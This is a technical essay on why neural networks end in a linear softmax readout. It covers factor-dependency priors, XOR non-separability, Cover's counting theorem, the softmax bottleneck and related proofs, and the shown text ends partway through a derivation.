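# Simple factor relationships and linear readouts in neural networks

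## The assumption behind a linear final layer

A neural network that sorts inputs into categories usually works in two stages. Many nonlinear layers turn the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into a vector of numbers. The final layer, called the softmax layer, computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each category and converts the sums into probabilities. Because this layer is so simple, the earlier layers must do any complicated processing the task requires. Textbooks describe this design as an assumption that the properties behind the data relate to one another in simple ways, and that flat boundaries can separate the categories once the network has computed those properties.

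The vector that a network computes at a given layer is a representation of the input, and the vector's entries are features. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) uses an example from arithmetic to explain why the choice of representation matters. Most people can divide 210 by 6 on paper, but to divide CCX by VI, most would first convert to Arabic numerals. The Roman numerals carry the same information, but long division needs Arabic numerals. Similarly, the lower layers of a classifier convert the input into a form that the softmax layer can use.

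An input's factors of variation, or factors, are the underlying properties that produced it. In a photograph they include the light sources, the shapes of the objects and their surface materials. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, says it is not obvious what should count as a factor, and suggests that factors may be whatever one could change without changing the rest. An object's colour and position both pass that test.

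### The softmax layer and its flat boundaries

Write h for the features in the last hidden layer. The softmax layer holds a weight vector w_i and a constant b_i for each class i. It computes the score w_i·h + b_i, a weighted sum of the features plus the constant, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i | h) = exp(w_i·h + b_i) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a shop that sorts product photos into ten kinds of clothing, which requires ten scores. A language model needs one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

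The formula contains exponentials, but the decisions it leads to are linear. Divide the probability of class i by that of class j, take the logarithm, and the shared denominator drops out:

log [p(i | h) / p(j | h)] = (w_i − w_j)·h + (b_i − b_j)

Class i gets the higher probability exactly where the right-hand side is positive. The boundary, where it equals zero, is a hyperplane, which is a line with two features and a plane with three. Two classes are linearly separable when some hyperplane has all the examples of one class on one side and all the examples of the other class on the opposite side. With many classes, the region where a given class has the highest probability is an intersection of half-spaces, so it cannot have holes or be split into separate pieces.

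A linear readout is a predictor that computes only weighted sums of the features plus a constant. The softmax layer is the usual example. Researchers also train linear readouts, called linear probes, to test whether a property such as colour can be read from a given layer of a trained network. They freeze the network's weights and fit the probe to the features at that layer.

### Red cars and green trucks

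Goodfellow and colleagues use vehicles to illustrate the limits of a linear readout. Suppose the representation has just two features, colour c (0 for red, 1 for green) and type t (0 for a truck, 1 for a car). The four kinds of vehicle sit at the corners of a square. The line c = 1/2 separates green vehicles from red ones, and the line t = 1/2 separates cars from trucks. A line can also separate a combination such as "red cars" from the rest, because t − c exceeds 1/2 only at that corner.

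If one class contains red cars and green trucks, and the other contains green cars and red trucks, no line can separate them. A separating line would require a score a·c + b·t + d that is positive for the first class and negative for the second, where c is 1 for green and 0 for red, and t is 1 for cars and 0 for trucks. The scores of the red car (b + d) and the green truck (a + d) add up to a + b + 2d, which would have to be positive. But the scores of the green car (a + b + d) and the red truck (d) add up to the same total, which would have to be negative. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR), in which an item belongs to the class if exactly one of two conditions holds.

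The restriction to a linear readout quickly rules out a larger share of groupings as the number of factors grows. With two two-valued factors, a straight line can separate six of the seven ways to divide the four corners into two groups, failing only when each group is a pair of opposite corners. With four such factors, a hyperplane can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 ways to assign a yes or a no to the sixteen combinations, under 3 percent.

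Goodfellow and colleagues accept the restriction because they think people typically want categories like "green objects" or "cars" and have little use for XOR categories. This is plausible for everyday nouns but less safe as a general rule. In English, "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark" are grammatical, while "the dog bark" and "the dogs barks" are not. Grammaticality here depends on whether the subject and verb match in number, which gives it the same structure as the vehicle problem. A network with a softmax layer can still learn agreement if a lower layer computes an extra feature for the match, such as the product of the subject's number and the verb's number, which is a low-order polynomial in the factors.

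A linear classifier that fails on the raw factors may succeed on features built from them. The wording in Goodfellow and colleagues' textbook does not distinguish these two cases. They write that a linear classifier on top of a learned representation h expresses a prior belief that the classes are "linearly separable as a function of the underlying causal factors" that h captures. This is a substantial claim about the world if h contains only the factors, but a much weaker one if h may contain any function of them that is useful in training, since enough layers can make almost any boundary linear.

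The sentence comes from an argument about generalisation. Suppose the input has d dimensions and each of n binary features records which side of a hyperplane the input falls on. Together the hyperplanes can divide the input space into as many as Σ_{j=0}^{d} C(n, j) regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of n items. For example, three lines can divide a plane into seven regions. For fixed d, the number of regions grows like n^d, while the number of parameters grows only like nd. A learner that could label every region separately would need an example from each. A linear classifier cannot label the regions independently, which Goodfellow and colleagues count as an advantage. In their example, a detector for "person" does not need to treat a woman with glasses differently from a man without them. The weak final layer acts as a regulariser, a restriction that discourages the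 network from fitting accidents of its training data. It also pushes the layers below towards features in which the classes are linearly separable.

Training pushes the lower layers to make the classes linearly separable only while those layers are still learning. Someone who adds a linear classifier to frozen features must assume that the features already separate the classes linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues write that this often happens naturally, but not always.

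### How the wording changed

The other half of the assumption, about how the factors relate to one another, comes from an older source, the review *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012). It lists ten general priors, which are assumptions about the world that aren't specific to any task and that a designer might build into a learning algorithm. They include smoothness (similar inputs should get similar outputs) and sparsity (only a few factors matter for any one input). The tenth is "simplicity of factor dependencies", meaning that in good high-level representations, the factors are related through simple, typically linear dependencies. *Representation Learning* gives many laws of physics as examples, and adds that anyone who puts a linear predictor on top of a learned representation makes this assumption.

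They gave no derivation and no example from physics. Hooke's law would be one, since the force in a spring is proportional to its extension. Newton's second law fits less easily because force is the product of mass and acceleration, and the relationship becomes linear only if all three quantities are expressed as logarithms. Whether a dependency counts as simple therefore depends on how the representation encodes each factor, which may be why they limited the statement to *good* representations.

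Bengio repeated the item almost word for word in 2013. In the same paper, he defined a representation as disentangling the factors if a simple transformation of its features, such as a linear one, can predict the factors, ideally using only a few of the features. A representation can have the first property without the second. Suppose that a network for the vehicle example computes the sum s = c + t and the difference u = c − t. Neither feature is colour or type, but a linear readout can recover both factors, since c = (s + u)/2 and t = (s − u)/2. The factors are then recovered up to a linear map, meaning that they are all present but mixed by a matrix. The word "disentangled" is best kept for the stricter case, in which each factor has its own coordinate or small group of coordinates. A linear readout does equally well in both cases, because its weights can undo the mixing. For the same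 reason, mixing of this kind doesn't help it separate the XOR classes.

The textbook introduced independence into the discussion. Its January 2015 draft chapter, *Distributed Representations*, describes the extreme case of a representation whose distribution is easy to model as one where the elements of h are marginally independent, meaning that they vary independently over the whole dataset. The chapter distinguishes being easy to model from being disentangled, since a representation that maps every input to zero is extremely easy to model but useless. It then explicitly assumes that the two properties coincide for most problems of interest.

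By the published edition, independence had moved into the old list. Goodfellow and colleagues dropped the phrase "typically linear" and named marginal independence as the simplest possible dependency:

P(h) = Π_i P(h_i)

In words, the joint probability of all the factors is the product of their separate probabilities. The text also calls two looser conditions reasonable: linear dependence, and any dependence that can be captured by a shallow autoencoder, which is a network with very few layers that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The closing remark changed too. The assumption is now made when someone puts "a linear predictor or a factorized prior" on top of a learned representation.

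### Two claims in one sentence

A linear predictor and a factorised prior involve different assumptions. A factorised prior concerns P(h), how often each combination of factors occurs, while a linear predictor concerns P(y | h), the distribution of the label given the features. Neither assumption implies the other, as the vehicle example shows.

If all four kinds of vehicle are equally common, colour and type are independent, which is as simple a relationship as two factors can have. Even then, no linear readout can separate the XOR classes. Colour and type become strongly dependent when nearly all cars are green and nearly all trucks are red, but the line c = 1/2 still separates green vehicles from red ones just as well.

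The two can also interact in a misleading way. If we remove every green truck from the data, colour and type become dependent, and only three corners of the square remain occupied. If the task is still to separate red cars and green trucks from the rest, the rule "t − c exceeds 1/2" now classifies every remaining example correctly. A softmax layer trained on these data could reach perfect accuracy, but it would then misclassify green trucks.

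The textbook's pairing makes sense on one reading, in which the label y is itself one of the factors that produced the input. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this case in the same chapter. The relationship between y and the other factors is then a factor dependency, and using a linear predictor assumes that it is linear. But this reading fits badly with marginal independence. If y is independent of all the other factors, they carry no information about it, even in combination. A readout can then succeed only if y itself is among the features, and it only has to pick out the right coordinate or undo a linear mixing. On this reading, the difficult part is getting y into the representation, and the independence of the factors does not guarantee that.

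Marginal independence is also a strong assumption about real data. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, uses a set of images with four shapes in four colours. When all sixteen combinations are equally common, each has probability 1/16, which is the product of 1/4 for its shape and 1/4 for its colour. Removing one combination breaks this equality. If the other fifteen stay equally common, the affected shape and colour each have probability 3/15, so independence would predict a probability of 1/25 for a combination that never occurs. Sometimes the factors are dependent in the world itself, and better sampling would not make them independent. Ridgeway gives the example of facial hair and gender, where a model with independent factors for the two would generate bearded women as often as bearded men. A linear readout of either factor does not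 require them to be independent.

### A model with independent factors built in

The claim about P(h) is useful in generative models, which learn the distribution of the data and can produce new examples. Rippel and Adams (2013), in *High-Dimensional Probability Estimation with Deep Density Models*, trained an invertible map from the data to a space where the distribution approximately factorises. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, chose a prior for h that satisfies the product formula exactly, with independent coordinates that usually each have a standard logistic or Gaussian distribution. They trained an invertible network f so that h = f(x) follows this prior as closely as possible.

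The training objective is the exact log-likelihood of the data x:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p_d(f_d(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

The first term rewards the network for sending data to places where the prior density is high. With this term alone, the network could squeeze all the data onto the peak of the prior. The second term measures how much f stretches or shrinks space around x, and it exactly offsets the gain from squeezing.

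This determinant is normally slow to compute for a deep network. Dinh and colleagues avoided this by splitting the input into two halves, x_1 and x_2. A layer leaves the first half unchanged and shifts the second by an amount that depends on the first: y_1 = x_1 and y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1). The function m can be a neural network of any complexity, because inverting the layer takes only a subtraction, x_2 = y_2 − m(y_1), and the determinant is always 1. The halves swap roles from layer to layer, and every dimension can influence every other after three layers. Dinh and colleagues used four, then rescaled each coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the model reached a test log-likelihood of 5,372, against 3,622 for the best earlier result they knew of, though the earlier number is only a lower bound.

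NICE uses no labels. It assumes that the factors are independent, but assumes nothing about which classes someone might later want to tell apart. Even a model that fits the data well and has perfectly independent coordinates may not have recovered the true factors, or a representation that suits a linear readout. Suppose two true factors follow independent standard Gaussian distributions. Rotating the plane they span gives new coordinates that are also independent standard Gaussians, with the same likelihood, and a linear readout can reverse the rotation. But one can also rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which winds the plane into a spiral. The distribution is again unchanged and the coordinates are still independent, but a straight boundary in the original factors becomes a curve that no linear readout can follow.

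### The depth hypothesis

Neither claim would be very useful if it applied to raw pixels, where a change of lighting alters almost every number at once. The assumption is relevant to deep networks because of a further hypothesis that deeper layers hold more abstract and better disentangled features.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent argue for the abstraction part on the grounds that networks can build abstract concepts out of less abstract ones, and that a deep network can reuse the same intermediate feature along many paths, whose number may grow exponentially with depth. Abstract features also tend to be invariant to small local changes in the input, which makes them highly nonlinear functions of it. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the factors that can vary almost independently, such as a person's gender and whether they wear glasses, are likely to be high-level and related to the pixels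 in a very nonlinear way, so it takes many layers to extract them. The abstraction part is now standard teaching. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, describes the layers of an image classifier as a hierarchy of increasingly abstract features, starting from simple edges and colours.

The claim about disentangling is bolder. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) formally hypothesize that deeper representations "can better disentangle the underlying factors of variation", and they test one consequence experimentally. Their example is a feature that swaps black and white throughout an image. The swap changes nearly every pixel value, but only one number in a representation that has a coordinate for it. They also describe partial disentangling, in which some features become more informative about one factor and less informative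 about the others. They credit the idea to Bengio's earlier work from 2009 and note that some deep learning algorithms seemed to help, but "it is not clear why, and to what extent in general (if any)".

A year later Bengio was still cautious. He cited one encouraging result, a model trained on unlabelled Amazon customer reviews in which some hidden units specialised in the kind of product and others in whether the review was positive, although the separation was never perfect. But he also described an artificial image task, from his work with Caglar Gulcehre, on which deep supervised networks failed, as did every other general-purpose method the two had tried. A network could solve the task when they gave it a fully disentangled version of the input, but unsupervised training on the raw images did not produce enough disentangling for a network to succeed.

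Most of this early discussion concerned networks that learn without labels, whereas a softmax classifier is trained with them. Both Bengio and the 2012 review distinguish disentangling from invariance. A disentangled representation keeps the factors and separates them, while an invariant one loses sensitivity to some of them. Training on labels rewards invariance as readily as disentangling. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks can reach perfect accuracy even if its last hidden layer keeps no information about colour.

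## What a linear readout requires of the features

The softmax layer's log-odds between any two classes i and j are a linear function of the features h, so its probabilities can match the true ones only if the true log-odds are linear in h as well. Bayes' rule shows what this demands of the data. The probability of class i given the features is p(h | i) p(i) / p(h), where p(i) is the share of all examples that belong to class i and p(h | i) is the distribution of the features within that class. Dividing by the same expression for class j cancels p(h):

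log [p(i | h) / p(j | h)] = log [p(h | i) / p(h | j)] + log [p(i) / p(j)]

The last term is a constant, which the biases can supply. The rest depends on how the feature distributions of the two classes differ. Marginal independence is a property of p(h), the feature distribution over the whole dataset, which no longer appears in the expression.

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) puts the same result in the language of physics. For data x and a class y, it calls −ln p(x | y) the Hamiltonian, a physicist's term for energy. Bayes' rule then becomes a softmax of the negative Hamiltonians, with biases set by the class frequencies. A network that computes every class's Hamiltonian needs only a softmax layer on top to give correct probabilities, and it can leave out any part that all the classes share.

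Choosing the more likely class does not require the log-odds to be linear in the features. If the true log-odds were (w·h)³, the boundary would still be the hyperplane w·h = 0, so a linear readout could pick the more likely class every time but assign it the wrong probability.

### Independence given the class

Suppose the features are independent given the class, so that they vary independently among examples of the same class. Then p(h | i) is a product with one factor for each feature, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

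log [p(i | h) / p(j | h)] = Σ_k log [p(h_k | i) / p(h_k | j)] + log [p(i) / p(j)]

Each feature adds its own piece of evidence, whatever the values of the others. For the log-odds to be linear, each piece must also be a straight-line function of its feature. Features with only two values always meet this condition, because a straight line can pass through any two points. If 80 percent of spam messages contain a link and 20 percent of other messages do, a link adds log 4 (about 1.39) to the log-odds of spam, and having no link subtracts the same amount. A weight of 2.77 and a constant of −1.39 reproduce both values.

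Continuous features may or may not meet it, and Gaussian classes show both outcomes. Let the features of class i follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_i and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Up to a constant,

log p(h | i) = −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_iᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_iᵀΣ⁻¹μ_i

If class j has the same covariance matrix, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for both classes and cancels. This leaves (μ_i − μ_j)ᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant, which is exactly linear. The features don't have to be independent given the class here, since Σ can contain any correlations.

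If the covariance matrices differ, the term −½ hᵀ(Σ_i⁻¹ − Σ_j⁻¹)h remains and the log-odds are quadratic in h. For example, a single feature might have mean zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class i and 3 in class j. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds are log 3 − (4/9)h², so class i is more likely whenever h lies between −1.57 and 1.57. A linear readout of h alone can't separate this interval from the values on both sides of it, because it has only one threshold. But if the layer below also supplies h² as a feature, the log-odds are linear in the features again.

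### Independence over the whole dataset

None of these derivations used marginal independence. The vehicle example shows that a linear readout can fail when the factors are independent and succeed when they are correlated.

In the XOR case, when all four kinds of vehicle are equally common, colour and type are independent overall, but within a class each determines the other. Neither factor alone carries any information about the class. A softmax layer trained on the two factors minimises its loss by setting its weights to zero and giving each class a probability of one half for every input, as it would with no features.

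The log-odds can be exactly linear even when the features are strongly correlated. For example, suppose two Gaussian features each have variance 1 within each class, and their correlation within each class is 0.9. The first feature has a mean of 1 in class i and 0 in class j, and the second has the same mean in both. Over the whole dataset, their correlation is about 0.8. The log-odds are still exactly linear, with weights of 5.26 on the first feature and −4.74 on the second. The second feature doesn't help distinguish the classes on its own, but it gets a large weight because subtracting it removes noise that the two features share. With equally common classes, the readout is right 87 percent of the time. If the features were uncorrelated within each class, the best readout would be right only 69 percent of the time.

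Marginal independence and independence given the class can exclude each other. Suppose there are two classes, with frequencies p and 1 − p, and two features that are independent given the class. Their covariance over the whole dataset is p(1 − p)Δ₁Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the class means. This is zero only if at least one feature has the same mean in both classes. If both means differ, the features must be correlated overall, as is true of any two informative two-valued features that are independent given the class. Requiring marginal independence, which Goodfellow and colleagues' textbook describes as the simplest relationship between factors, therefore rules out one of the easiest cases for a linear readout.

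### Mixed features and sparse weights

A linear readout doesn't need disentangled features either, because its weights can undo the mixing. If an invertible matrix A mixes the features h into Ah, replacing the weight matrix W with WA⁻¹ gives the same scores, since (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

A linear readout has equally good weights available whether the features are disentangled or mixed by an invertible matrix. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved that training finds these weights if it maximises the likelihood of the training labels, with no penalty on the weights, and has a unique best solution. The trained readout then makes the same prediction for every input in both cases. This holds for small training sets too, so disentangling alone does not reduce the number of labels that such a readout needs.

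Linear mixing neither improves nor harms separability as long as it keeps distinct points distinct. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* for a score based on the half-space that contains every example of the target class and the fewest examples of other classes. The score stays the same even if the map includes a constant shift or leads into a space with more dimensions. In a layer that applies such a map and then a nonlinear activation function, any gain in separability must therefore come from the activation function. The linear step still matters because it sets the coordinates on which the activation function acts, and a poor choice can undo separation that earlier layers achieved.

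Disentangling becomes useful when there is a preference for sparse readout weights, meaning that most are zero. If a task depends on only a few of the factors, the ideal readout of disentangled features has nonzero weights for those few alone. If a matrix L has mixed the features, the ideal weights W become WL⁻¹, which may have no zeros. In the vehicle example, reading colour takes one weight from the original features but two from their sum and difference. A limit on the number of nonzero weights can therefore exclude the best readout of mixed features while still allowing the best readout of disentangled features.

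Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 100 Gaussian features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. The target was a weighted sum of five of the features plus a little noise. They made a mixed version of the features by multiplying them by a random rotation-like matrix, and then compared lasso and ridge regression. Lasso penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and drives many of them to zero, while ridge penalises their squares and only shrinks them.

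With 25 training examples, lasso on the disentangled features explained more than half of the variance in new data, while lasso on the mixed features and ridge regression on either set explained almost none. Lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the disentangled features and 150 on the mixed ones. Ridge regression did equally well on both because rotating the features leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The advantage of disentangling shrank as the share of useful features rose from 5 to 80 percent. Weight decay, which is common in deep learning, is a ridge-type penalty, so an ordinary softmax layer benefits little from disentangling.

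Conversely, Lachapelle and colleagues proved that if many tasks share one representation, and each task's readout must be as sparse as the task allows, then the best representation is disentangled. Their theorem allows the factors to be statistically dependent, but it requires sufficiently varied tasks. In their example with three factors, each of three tasks adds up a different pair. One representation that mixes all three factors serves these tasks equally well, also with two nonzero weights per task, so requiring sparsity does not single out the disentangled representation.

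### Counting the separable groupings

Invertible mixing never changes which groupings of the data a hyperplane can produce. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives their number. Take N points described by n features, and suppose they are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane passes through more than n of them. Of the 2^N ways to assign a yes or a no to each point, a readout with a constant term can produce exactly

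2 Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(N − 1, k)

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of N − 1 items. Cover and Efron trace the geometry behind this count to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

For two two-valued factors, the formula counts 14 of the 16 labelings of the square's corners as linearly separable. The other two are XOR and its opposite. With more factors, the formula overestimates the number because the corners are no longer in general position. For example, each face of a cube contains four corners.

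| Two-valued factors | Combinations | Possible labelings | Bound from Cover's formula | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 128 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 3,882 | 1,882 |

The separable share falls from 88 percent to 41 percent to 3 percent.

By the same formula, every labeling is separable if the number of points is no larger than the number of weights, counting the constant as one. At twice as many points as weights, exactly half of the labelings are separable, and the fraction falls abruptly around this threshold. An approximation in the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that a readout with 1,000 weights can produce nearly all the labelings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 of the labelings of 2,200 points. Linear separability is therefore weak evidence about a representation when there are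 few examples compared with features, since even random features would separate the classes.

### Products of factors

For two bits x₁ and x₂, adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature makes all 16 labelings linearly separable. The four inputs become the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which do not lie in one plane, so a weighted sum plus a constant can take any chosen values at the four points. XOR, for example, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

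The same method works for any number of bits. As Lin and colleagues point out, any function of n bits is a weighted sum of the products of every subset of the bits, where the empty subset gives the constant term. There are 2^n such products, which is 8 for three bits and over a million for 20. With all of them as features, a linear readout can represent any function of the bits, but nothing makes it generalise to combinations missing from its training data. A useful representation has to contain the products needed for the task and leave out most of the others.

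Physics gives one reason to expect that only low-order products matter. Lin and colleagues observe that the Hamiltonians of physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4. The Hamiltonian of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, is quadratic in position and momentum, and that of the standard model of particle physics has degree 4. They offer several explanations. Small disturbances allow a Taylor approximation with few terms, high-order terms tend to become negligible at large scales, and sums of many small influences tend towards Gaussian distributions, whose Hamiltonians are quadratic. If the classes differ by such a polynomial, a softmax layer can give the right probabilities once the layers below have computed its terms.

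The number of terms rises steeply with the number of factors. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms. For 10 factors at degree 2 this is 66, made up of a constant, 10 single factors, 10 squares and 45 products of two different factors. For 1,000 factors it is 501,501, and at degree 4 it is about 42 billion. A low degree alone therefore does not keep the readout small. Lin and colleagues add two regularities, locality and symmetry. If each variable interacts only with its neighbours, the number of quadratic terms grows in proportion to n instead of n². If the same rule also applies everywhere, as it would for air pressure recorded at successive moments, they count three independent parameters.

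Computing a product is cheap for a network. Lin and colleagues showed that four hidden neurons with almost any smooth activation function σ can approximate one as closely as desired. For small u and v,

[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ″(0)) ≈ uv

because the constant, linear and squared terms cancel. Depth helps with longer products. Multiplying ten continuous variables in a single hidden layer takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 neurons, by another of their theorems. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, which takes nine multiplications and a few dozen neurons.

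Some physical laws are not polynomials at all. Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², divides by the square of the distance, but like Newton's second law it becomes linear in logarithms:

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

A linear readout of the logarithms could determine whether the force exceeds a given threshold. But if a second body pulls in the same direction, the two forces add, and the logarithm of their total is not a linear function of their separate logarithms. Because logarithms make multiplication linear but not addition, a network that has to multiply and add needs a nonlinear step somewhere before the readout.

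The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that the argument from physics explains much about recognising objects. They object that the relevant functions are those that identify a dog from pixels, and that nobody has shown these to be simple or familiar. Lin and colleagues had conceded part of this, writing that if one observes generic functions of the underlying variables instead of the variables themselves, "the result will generally be a mess." Each pixel in a photograph is such a function, since it depends on shape, lighting and viewpoint together.

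Batterman and Woodward propose that networks recognise objects from correlations among three or more pixels. They analysed MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after converting the images to pure black and white. For each digit, they computed how often two pixels a fixed distance apart were both white, and how often three pixels in a fixed arrangement were all white. The three-pixel patterns distinguished the digits noticeably better than the two-pixel ones, for example when separating sevens from fours.

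This evidence weakens the physics argument less than it appears to. A three-pixel correlation is an average of products of three pixel values, so it is a polynomial of degree 3. Also, the analysis compared averages over whole classes and didn't classify individual images. A stronger objection is that a general cubic polynomial in MNIST's 784 pixels has about 81 million terms. The physics doesn't determine which terms separate a dog from a cat, or guarantee that a cubic is enough for photographs.

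### More classes than features

Two further limits apply even when the layers below can compute any function. One arises only when there are more classes than features, as in language models, which compute scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand features.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, described the limit with matrices. In their matrix A, each row is a context (the text so far), each column is a token, and each entry is the true log-probability that the token comes next. The model's scores form a matrix HWᵀ, where each row of H holds the d features for one context and each row of W holds the weights for one token. The rank of HWᵀ, which is the number of independent directions its rows span, is at most d. Softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, but adding such constants changes the rank by at most one. So if d is less than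 rank(A) − 1, the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its lower layers are.

The theorem matters in practice only if A has a high rank. Yang and colleagues could not prove this, because nobody knows the true probabilities of a natural language. They argued for it on the grounds that word probabilities are sensitive to context ("north" often precedes "korea" in world news but rarely in a textbook on US history) and that there is no known set of a few hundred basic meanings that could generate the rest. They also built a model without the limit, which averages the probabilities of several softmax layers. Averaging the features before a single softmax would not have removed the limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test of news text, the model lowered the perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of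 equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

Later work found the limit on probabilities milder than the theorem might suggest. The limit can prevent some tokens from ever being the most probable. Without biases, this happens to a token whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, so it is a weighted average of them. The token's score is then the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched for such tokens with an exact method that also handles biases. They found none in seven language models and some in 13 of 143 translation models. Most were rare or garbled tokens that should hardly affect translation quality.

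The probabilities of the most likely tokens are also less constrained than the full distribution. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that two features are enough to give the top token its correct probability to any desired precision, for any vocabulary size. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, showed that even a random weight matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens at once. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice, but the evidence it cites includes the results of Grivas and colleagues and of Basri and Jacobs, which both suggest that the effect is small.

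*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) is the most direct test of Yang and colleagues' hypothesis. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in the training data of the Pythia language models. He then fitted a score matrix to these distributions, with rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The matrix fitted the distributions far better than any trained Pythia model did, including one with 12 billion parameters, so the rank limit explains little of the models' error on this sample. The sample is small next to the roughly 300 billion predictions made in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more contexts. The features were also fitted as free parameters, so no network had to compute them from text.

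Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck harms the model during training. The training error specifies how every token's score should change, and the output layer compresses this signal to d numbers before passing it back to the rest of the network. In five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the signal lost between 95 and 99 percent of its norm at this step. This figure alone doesn't prove harm, because the lost part consists of changes to the scores that no change in the features could have produced.

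Their training experiments are more persuasive. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with identical lower layers and output layers restricted to ranks from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed about a sixteenth of the training text to match the rank-32 model's final loss. Another experiment used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A network with 576 features can represent this rule for any vocabulary, but with 131,072 symbols it failed to learn the rule properly at any learning rate they tried. A linear readout can therefore be adequate for a task and still make the right features hard to learn.

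### Classes that are linked

The last limit concerns the shape of the classes. If two classes lie on interlocking rings in three-dimensional space, one on each ring, no plane can separate them. Ren and Lim (2026) proved in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that the layers below a linear readout have to unlink such rings before the readout can separate them.

Their proof uses the linking number, an integer that counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. This number stays the same under any continuous deformation in which the curves never touch each other. Suppose a plane separates the two curves after the network has transformed them. Each curve can then shrink to a point on its own side of the plane without meeting the other. Two separate points have a linking number of zero, so the transformed curves must too. Interlocking rings, however, start with a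 linking number of 1 or −1.

Some networks cannot make this change at any depth. Ren and Lim considered networks with three units in every layer and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. An invertible linear step preserves the linking number, though it may flip the sign. A linear step that flattens space into fewer dimensions forces linked curves to intersect, and no later layer can separate them. ReLU preserves the linking number as long as the curves stay apart. The same holds in d dimensions for suitable higher-dimensional shapes, if every layer is d units wide and every activation function is monotonic.

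A network can unlink the rings by folding space or adding dimensions. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can combine with ReLU to compute the absolute value, since |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x). This folds one half of the space onto the other. Attention, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text, can also unlink the rings. So can activation functions that fall before they rise, such as GELU. Extra width works as well, because linked rings can be separated in four dimensions.

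Polynomial features provide such extra dimensions, but separating the two rings takes a polynomial of at least degree three. Let the first ring be the unit circle in the x–y plane and the second a unit circle in the x–z plane centred at x = 1. Along the x-axis, the first ring passes through −1 and 1 and the second through 0 and 2, so the classes alternate. A separating function has to change sign three times along this line, which no quadratic polynomial can do. The cubic −(x + ½)(x − ½)(x − 3/2) + y² − z² is positive on the whole first ring and negative on the whole second. A linear readout that receives x, x², x³, y² and z² as features can therefore separate the rings, which it could not do from x, y and z alone.

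Most image networks are wide enough that the theorem does not apply to them. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, and a first layer with 64 channels at full resolution outputs 65,536. Even so, Ren and Lim found signs of linking between classes in CIFAR-10, and the more strongly linked pairs tended to be harder for networks that could not fold space.

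## Proofs about what softmax training does to the layer below

Training adjusts the layers below a linear readout until the readout succeeds, and several theorems describe the resulting features. Under their assumptions, the last hidden layer of a perfectly trained network contains the factors that affect the label, up to a linear map. That layer keeps only the label under other assumptions, which are closer to how people train image classifiers.

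### Networks with equal predictions

The simplest theorem compares two networks and assumes nothing about the factors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered two networks that give every input the same class probabilities, each through a softmax readout of M features. Write f(x) and f′(x) for their features, and w_i and w′_i for their weight vectors. Leaving out the biases, which only add a constant shift, equal log-odds mean that for every pair of classes

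(w_i − w_j)·f(x) = (w′_i − w′_j)·f′(x)

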